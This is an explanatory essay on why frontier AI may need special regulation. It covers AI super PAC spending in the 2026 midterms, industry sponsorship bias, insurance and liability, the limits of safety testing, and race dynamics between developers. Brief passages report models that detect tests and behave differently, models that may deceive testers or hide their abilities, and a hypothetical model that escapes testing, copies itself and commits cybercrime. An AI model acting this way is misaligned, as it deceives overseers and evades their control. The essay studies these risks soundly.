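Funders can try to change the law as well as the research. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two networks of super PACs (campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Their firm holds a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026).

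Public First's money comes largely from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, part of the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Such a condition has limited force, because the donation can free up a group's other money for elections.

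Estimates of the total vary. Technology writer Molly White's tracker counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Part of the gap arises because the tracker covers only Congress, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. If Public First's figure is right, the network that favoured stricter rules spent more than its opponent. But other companies also spent money on state races, which had drawn more than $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

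The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and so was not an obvious ally for Leading the Future.

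In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of which group was more effective, because Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Its candidate lost in its biggest competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. By then, Brockman had dropped plans to give another $25 million, after many OpenAI employees objected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

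Altman may be right about winning votes, but the money can have other effects. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or weakening a bill is much easier than passing one, so opponents of regulation need fewer allies in Congress than its supporters do. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future also planned from the start to leave AI out of its advertisements and talk about subjects such as immigration. Voters who saw these advertisements might never learn that AI investors had paid for them, or what the investors wanted in return.

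### Whether sponsors change findings

The best evidence that sponsorship alters research comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Two assessors extracted the data from each paper and judged its risk of bias.

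Studies sponsored by industry were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as likely (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for overall conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered there.

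Industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks and better at blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who is receiving the treatment), so carelessness does not explain the difference. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) notes that a sponsor can influence the outcome through how it frames the question or designs the study. For instance, a company could run a careful trial comparing its new painkiller with a low dose of an old one, but that might not show whether the new drug is better than the old one at its usual dose.

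Companies may get better results because they sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, but that would not explain why the researchers in these trials also describe their results more generously. The conclusions of industry studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This finding rests on only six papers, but it suggests that at least some of the difference is bias.

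A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has similar opportunities. It chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out those abilities, and writes the summary. But the evidence about AI research mostly concerns who has ties to industry, and does not show that those ties change the findings. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers in leading journals on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article about AI policy by 17 authors, 5 of whom had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

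Research on social media is a closer parallel than medicine because some of the same companies are involved. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five prominent papers disclosed a tie to industry. After also looking for undisclosed ties, including those of reviewers and editors, it concluded that only one in five was likely to have been fully independent of industry. Papers with industry ties also favoured some topics over others. AI research probably has the same problem, though the size of the effect may differ from that in drug trials.

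### How much AI research industry does

Industry's share of AI research depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 91.6% | Stanford HAI |
| All AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| The 100 most-cited AI publications, 2024 | 6% | Stanford HAI |
| Papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledge industry funding, 2022 | 9% | Gnewuch and Ruas |

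Companies build nearly all the notable models but write a small share of the papers. Industry produced 87 notable models in 2025, and academia produced one. In 2022, industry working alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited publications. That number has since fallen, which fits the pattern of companies publishing less of what they know. The count leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities, so it understates their role.

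The share of conference papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%. These figures are a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and free computing time may not count as funding. Between 2018 and 2022, the typical industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. One reason is that companies create tools that many researchers use and cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's code library for building AI.

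Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as insular, but their own data weaken this criticism. Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers only 2% more than average, and the tendency to cite their own kind is even stronger among papers with other kinds of funding, or none. The stronger reason for concern is that almost nobody outside industry can build a frontier model, so if a developer misreports how it trained one, a university cannot train another to check.

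### Whether any funder lacks a special interest

Venture capitalists and cloud companies have financial interests that the public does not share. Public shareholders are a less clear case, because many people own shares through a pension. Someone who owns shares across the whole economy would lose money in an AI disaster that harmed other companies, however well Anthropic did. But most of the world's population owns no shares, and would bear the risk without any of the return.

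A government acts only for its own public. The American and Chinese publics may each want their country to lead in AI, but only one country can. For the rest of the world, a government that pays developers to win this contest is a funder with a strategic interest. Public research grants are closer to neutral, especially when scientists propose the topics. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme appeared more often than any other funding agency in the data Gnewuch and Ruas collected, but the EU still has an interest in the success of European industry.

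Open Philanthropy owned no stock in OpenAI, and the public presumably shares its wish to avoid a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's stake was ideological because it held particular views about which dangers matter most and how to reduce them. It also disclosed personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic. None of this shows that the grant was a mistake, but an outside applicant would not have had those ties.

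Campaign money spent to promote AI safety raises the same difficulty. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White says the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect them to suit it better than they suit OpenAI.

Almost every funder has a special interest, so having one is no reason to distrust one funder more than another. It is more useful to ask what a funder would gain from an outcome that hurts everyone else. Unlike a safety charity, a cloud company earns money from a reckless training run, though the charity may waste money on a danger that never arrives.

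### The charges of hype and regulatory capture

Developers who warn about AI also have an interest in being believed. Critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem more valuable, because a model that could threaten civilisation must be very capable, and investors pay for capability. Critics also accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that keep out new competitors.

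The evidence for the charge of hype is mixed. Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophe, and investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 had grown by 1,300% to $16.3 billion, according to WGCU, which is enough to explain the valuation without the warnings. Developers also sometimes play down the danger. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but left that threat out. It would be odd to omit extinction before so large an audience if talking about it were mainly a sales technique.

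That page accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its main reply is that a speaker's motive does not settle whether the claim is true, so the danger may be real or imaginary whether or not warnings about it are profitable. The page adds that the book's authors and others warned about the danger years before these companies existed, when they had no corporate reason to do so.

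This reply is right about the danger itself, but motive still matters when people have to take a developer's word. Suppose a company announces that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, but lets nobody else test it. The public must then rely mostly on the company's honesty, so it should ask what the company gains from the announcement. If independent scientists test the model and find the same ability, the motive hardly matters. The same caution applies to investors who deny the danger, since they gain from lighter rules.

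The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the remedy and can be true even if the danger is real. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, makes this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development and outside evaluators inside every leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei consistently asks for rules that would favor Anthropic, such as requiring competitors to adopt tests it already runs.

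Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the company's employees working beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

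The argument about advantage is weaker than the argument about independence, because a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. A law requiring restaurants to wash their vegetables would give an advantage to a restaurant that already does so, since only its rivals would have new costs, but it would also benefit customers. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, even though it would supposedly hurt their companies. This is evidence against the idea that it was designed only to hurt them, but all three companies might benefit from rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow.

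Karpf's point about who pays the evaluators is stronger, and it applies whatever Amodei's motives are. Bank regulation partly addresses it. American national banks still fund their own oversight, but they pay fees to a federal regulator that employs the examiners and decides what they look at, so a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot withhold the examiner's salary.

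## How future harms set frontier AI apart from ordinary goods

Step 3 of the special-case argument is the prediction that frontier AI will fail to meet the conditions on costs, damages and mistakes that make general law sufficient for most goods. This may be true of some harms but not others. The same model could give a traveller bad advice about a refund and help a terrorist make a pathogen, and markets deal with these two harms very differently.

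### Costs that fall on outsiders

If a travel agency's chatbot misleads customers about how to cancel a booking, the agency loses their business. The agency therefore has a reason to pay for a safer chatbot, and developers have a reason to build one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models such a market, in which one developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. The developer and the businesses can all pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work to others. So the profit motive leads companies to pay for some safety without regulation, though perhaps not enough.

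Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, every accident hurts the business that uses the AI, through a damaged reputation or a regulator's penalty. But many real harms fall on people who are not customers at all. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if criminals planned an attack with several AI models, investigators might never learn which models had contributed. Harm can also cross borders. Someone in Kenya harmed by an American AI model cannot vote for the politicians who regulate its developer.

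*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk alongside carbon emissions, water depletion and electronic waste as possible external costs of AI, and argues that companies should pay for such costs. Charging for pollution is easier than charging for catastrophic risk, because a government can measure a data centre's emissions each year. It cannot directly measure a 1% chance of catastrophe, so it would have to rely on someone's estimate, and the developer would often know most about the model.

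### Whether those at risk have agreed to it

Outsiders would have less reason to complain if they had accepted the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, writing in August 2025 just before GPT-5's release, compares this with OpenAI's decision to release the model.

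Häggström admits that the cases differ. A new model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could put eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Unlike the company, the taxi driver also asks for permission. Häggström thinks these differences give the company an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. But the uncertainty about the probability could also weaken the comparison, because the true figure might be far below 1%. GPT-5 has since come out without causing a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence of safety, because a release with a 2% chance of disaster would still end harmlessly 98 times out of 100.

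Häggström would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance that a model ends civilisation, since crossing the street may well carry a higher one. A one in a million chance is harder to dismiss, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute whether one can simply multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

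The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that people name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He calls this the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying the figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction within 35 releases would exceed 50%. The risks may not be independent, though. If the main danger were a flaw in a training method that every model shares, a run of safe releases would be some evidence that the method was sound.

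A frontier AI developer can't get informed consent from eight billion people the way a doctor gets it from each patient. No large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one, Häggström notes, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The 2026 US midterms were at best a small step in that direction, since one of the two big campaign networks planned to leave AI out of its advertisements. American voters also can't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

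Ordinary goods commonly put people at risk without their individual consent, as cars do to pedestrians. Frontier AI differs because the possible harm is much larger and most of the people at risk have no say in the rules. No car crash can kill a whole country, and most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, under speed limits set by their own legislature.

A government has imposed this kind of risk too. Before the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström quotes a report by three of them, which found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The government went ahead without asking the rest of the world for permission.

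### A precaution that a company would decline

A hypothetical example shows how far a company's interests can differ from everyone else's. A developer worth $1 trillion has built a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. It can reduce that chance to 0.5% by spending $10 billion. If the catastrophe happens, the developer goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose the full value of their shares, but nothing more.

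| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $20 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.5% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain from the precaution | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result | $90 billion better off | $5 billion worse off |

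A developer that cares only about its shareholders' money declines this precaution because it would pay at most $5 billion for it, while society would gain from it at any price below $100 billion. The developer uses the same probabilities as everyone else, so it has not misjudged the danger.

A more valuable company has more to lose, so any developer worth over $2 trillion would take the precaution. Some of the largest technology companies are worth more than that. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the precaution would be worth $7.5 billion to its shareholders, which is less than it would cost. But these figures hold only if a catastrophe would certainly ruin the company responsible. If there were only an even chance of tracing the harm to its model, a developer would have to be worth more than $4 trillion for the precaution to be worth its cost.

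The difference disappears when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay in full. If the catastrophe would cost $20 billion instead of $20 trillion, halving the chance would save society $100 million on average, and it would save the developer the same amount if courts made it pay all the damages. The developer would then take every precaution whose benefit to society exceeded its cost.

Real managers also have consciences, and a large enough catastrophe would kill them and their families too. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, points out that each developer's recklessness endangers the employees of every other developer. The same expert observes that nobody could hold the developer liable after human extinction. This leaves developers with "privatized profits but socialized harms", and so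 an incentive to hurry and to spend too little on safety. Managers' fear for their own lives partly offsets that incentive, but they may still go ahead if they think the risk is small or that a rival will take it anyway.

### Whether developers could pay

The developer in the example is judgment-proof, because it could not pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies with too little to lose take less care. Research on drilling suggests that compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that must pay for accidents charges careless companies more, so carelessness costs them money before an accident happens.

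To find out whether AI developers have the same problem, Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but many smaller developers could not. In 2025 it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because their investors might have either provided the money or pulled out. Anthropic has since sold $93.5 billion of shares, so it could probably pay now.

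But $20 billion is only a thousandth of the loss in the example. Trout chose the figure because of the limits of insurance, and a catastrophe could cost far more. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, little more than a twentieth of a $20 trillion loss. The leading developers could therefore pay for a large industrial accident, but they are all judgment-proof for a global catastrophe.

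Even a developer with enough money may not end up paying for the harm it causes. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when the developer keeps its safety procedures secret. Responsibility may also be shared among the developer, the company that built an application on its model, and the person who used it. If a disaster is bad enough, the government may rescue the industry or compensate the victims, which further reduces what a developer expects to lose.

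Trout concludes that other problems matter more than judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for the harm it causes. Safety research is expensive at the outset, and competitors can copy the results. An accident at one company may damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company can rely on the others' caution. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the inability to pay is unimportant, because a $20 billion reserve would barely change what a company stood to lose in a $20 trillion catastrophe.

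Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason for caution, though the company did not pay for the research. But the paper also concludes that the market already handles small accidents fairly well without compulsory insurance, and those are the accidents AI insurers have covered so far.

### Whether people can learn from accidents

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. American nuclear companies realised that a disaster at any plant could ruin them all, so they set up an institute that inspects plants, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. Companies must belong to it to get a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licences. The accident forced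 this change but was limited enough for the industry to survive.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can rely on this kind of learning. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, and developers would not get a second attempt at preventing them. AI abilities may also improve before anyone has developed safeguards for them.

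If people cannot safely wait for an accident, they have to find the danger in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which accidents would otherwise reveal. The scores measure written commitments, so a developer may do more or less than its policy requires.

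Testing is also less reliable for AI than for a bridge or an engine. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Häggström considers tests for dangerous abilities circular, because the results are reliable only if the model is not deceiving the testers, and whether it would deceive them is one of the things they are trying to find out.

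Tests for dangerous capabilities can be useful even when their results are inconclusive. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Häggström therefore goes too far when he calls such tests, strictly speaking, useless. His objection will become stronger if models get better at hiding what they can do.

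People can still learn from many of AI's mistakes. A developer that finds its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice can retrain it, as a carmaker recalls faulty cars. Recalling an AI system is harder when hospitals, banks and schools depend on it, because withdrawing it disrupts their work, and impossible once outsiders have copies of its weights. A moderate AI disaster might also serve as a warning, as Three Mile Island did. So learning from mistakes fails completely only when a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident of the same kind first.

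### Why the same model can be both ordinary and special

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very costly (over $100 million). A customer who loses a little money by following a chatbot's bad advice has suffered a small product accident. A rare and costly product accident would happen if a programming tool introduced a fault into a major computer platform and caused widespread shutdowns. The clearest example of a catastrophe for outsiders is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

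Developers' incentives are most distorted for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout finds far less evidence of a problem with small, frequent accidents or with accidents that hurt customers. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer that fixed this would gain a large advantage over its rivals. But a developer that halved the chance of a rare catastrophe could not easily prove it, and few customers would pay more for the improvement.

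Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the harm that AI has caused so far, such as invented facts and copied text, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI. But policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far too low for a catastrophe. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be given higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question gave examples that included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, though the survey measures only researchers' opinions.

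The reassuring finding about small accidents applies better to customers than to outsiders. A woman whose classmate uses an AI model to make a fake intimate image of her cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Each case is too small to threaten the developer, and many victims will never sue. Frequent harm to outsiders can therefore need its own rules even when it is not catastrophic.

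A frontier model can therefore be an ordinary good in some respects and a special one in others. Contract law and competition are probably enough when it writes a dull advertisement or miscalculates a company's expenses, but they are not enough when it helps someone make a pathogen. Nuclear power stations similarly need special rules for meltdowns, but not for disputes over electricity bills. The special-case argument gives no reason to apply special rules to everything a model does, and doing so would burden millions of harmless uses.

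### How much it is worth spending to reduce the risk

The $20 trillion loss to society in the $1 trillion example is an assumption. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate what people should be willing to pay to avoid extinction. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he described two ways AI might cause extinction. Someone could use it to engineer a deadly virus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

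Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from a figure that US agencies use when they set safety rules. They value preventing one death at about $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one of them will die on average, so removing the risk is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 each:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000

This is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people can spread the cost by paying 5 to 10% of their income each year.

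How much to spend in practice depends on whether spending works. There is no point in paying $100,000 to remove a risk if the money will not reduce it. Jones expresses this in a formula, in which *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. The risk is 1%, and a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three numbers (0.01, 1% and 180) gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income to reduce the risk.

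Jones's full model allows the effectiveness of spending to change as spending rises. The main version assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, at most half of which can be removed by spending. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

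Because nobody knows the true figures, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. For example, the risk varied from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that could be avoided varied from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the main version had a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would be zero.

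These results give no weight to future generations. Giving them modest weight raises the average to 18.4% of GDP, but Jones's conclusion does not depend on longtermism, the view that the interests of distant generations should greatly influence decisions today. Häggström similarly calls future lives an impractical detour in this debate, since people alive today have enough to lose.

The 65% figure is the share of Jones's chosen scenarios in which spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile, not the probability that such spending is right, and different ranges would give a different share. The range for risk is cautious by the standards of AI researchers, whose median estimate in a large survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The figures for effectiveness are harder to defend, because nobody has spent close to a year's GDP on AI safety. Even 1% of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, more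 than seven times Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Jones makes a good case for spending much more, but the first few billion dollars would also test what such spending can achieve.

Companies have little reason to spend as much as the calculation shows would be worthwhile for society. Jones writes of "huge externalities" from AI developers' actions and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research as one possibility to study.

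### How much risk the benefits could justify

AI is also unusual because its future benefits may be so large. If it cured cancer, patients who had never paid a developer would benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction such progress could justify. He supposes that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual rate of American growth, but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. People must decide how long to use it, and they keep their gains if they stop before it kills everyone.

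According to Jones, it makes sense to continue developing AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is larger than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here the first number is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The second is about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption was about $40,000. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so at some point the second number exceeds the first and they should stop.

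When they should stop depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
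|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With risk aversion of 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first number falls to 5, already below 6, so they should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. His model cannot show whether to continue, but it shows that people who agree about the facts may reasonably disagree about whether to take the gamble.

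The same reasoning suggests that rich and poor people would choose differently. Someone who struggles to buy food gains much more from a doubling of income than a Californian software engineer does, and so may accept more risk. This makes the lack of consent more serious, because the people who decide how fast to develop AI are mostly rich. It also means a cautious policy could impose rich people's preferences on the poor.

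Jones found that people with high risk aversion, who are otherwise more cautious about AI, may accept a large risk of extinction if AI cures diseases and lengthens lives. The gain and the risk are then both measured in lives, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does for someone who is already rich.

The lives that advanced AI could save are a strong argument against delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives on average. The delay would easily be worthwhile if it let researchers reduce the risk from 2% to 1%, but it would be a disaster if they learned nothing useful. Delaying most ordinary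 goods, such as a better chair, matters much less because people can wait a year for them.

In Jones's later model, a richer future makes survival more valuable, so it is worth spending more to protect it. Expecting AI to cure most diseases is therefore a reason to support a much larger budget for safety research, even though it is also a reason to oppose a long pause.

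## Competition between developers and the cost of safety

Two petrol stations on the same road can each win customers by cutting prices. Both would earn more if neither did, but drivers benefit. AI developers also compete on price and quality, which helps their customers. But a developer can also get ahead by spending less time on safety, and the people harmed as a result may never have bought anything from it.

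### Why each firm cuts safety

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one can win. Each can be careful or hasty. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty firm beats a careful one nine times in ten. Each hasty firm also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would leave both firms with nothing. The table gives each firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

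| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 9, B 81 |
| **A is hasty** | A 81, B 9 | A 40, B 40 |

If B is careful, A expects $81 billion from haste and $50 billion from care. If B is hasty, A expects $40 billion from haste and $9 billion from care. Haste pays better either way, and the same is true for B. So both firms hurry and expect $40 billion each, although each would expect $50 billion if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a race to the bottom when developers cut safety because their rivals might. The petrol stations are in a prisoner's dilemma too, but the money they give up goes to drivers, whereas the public faces a 20% chance of catastrophe when both AI firms hurry.

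In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. Many later models build on theirs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their idea of "enmity", which measures how much a competitor minds a rival's victory. A firm that would be happy for a careful rival to win has little reason to risk a disaster, but the incentive grows the more the firm minds losing, and is strongest when it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

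The dilemma also depends on what the firms stand to lose. In the table, a catastrophe costs them only the prize. If it also destroyed other assets worth more than $310 billion to each firm, each would do better by taking care, whatever its rival did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes that racing is each side's best strategy. It argues that racing is against a competitor's own interests because it increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

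*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the risk of ruin appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of a firm's decision about when to deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not slow the race. This makes sense if a firm faces the same danger whether it or its rival deploys first. In the table, by contrast, a firm that chooses care removes half the danger, so a large enough loss would deter it. Whether a developer has a selfish reason to hold back therefore depends on whether its caution makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

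### Why more firms can mean more risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of firms affects the race to AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but makes an existential catastrophe ("doom") less likely if it does get there.

If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives, even though a competition authority would normally welcome the extra firms. An intuitive reason is that a firm's safety work protects it only if that firm wins the race to AGI. A firm with one equal rival wins half the time, but a firm with nine wins only one time in ten, so it gains less from making its own system safe and more from trying to get ahead.

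When enough firms compete, they keep racing even if winning has a negative expected value. Suppose safe AGI would earn the winner $100 billion, while doom would cost every firm $100 billion, whoever caused it. If the chance of doom is 40%, winning is worth $20 billion on average. If more firms join and the chance rises to 60%, winning is worth minus $20 billion on average, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival succeeds loses $60 billion on average, so it is still better off trying to win. Firms keep racing "because other firms are racing", as Dziuda explains on the website of UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

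Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn call the point at which the value of winning turns negative the critical market size. When every firm gets more resources, such as chips, AGI always arrives sooner, but doom becomes less likely below the critical size and more likely above it. The likely reason is that a firm competing for something valuable wants to survive to enjoy it, so it puts part of the extra resources into safety. A firm racing only to avoid losing has to match rivals who also have more resources, so it devotes more to speed.

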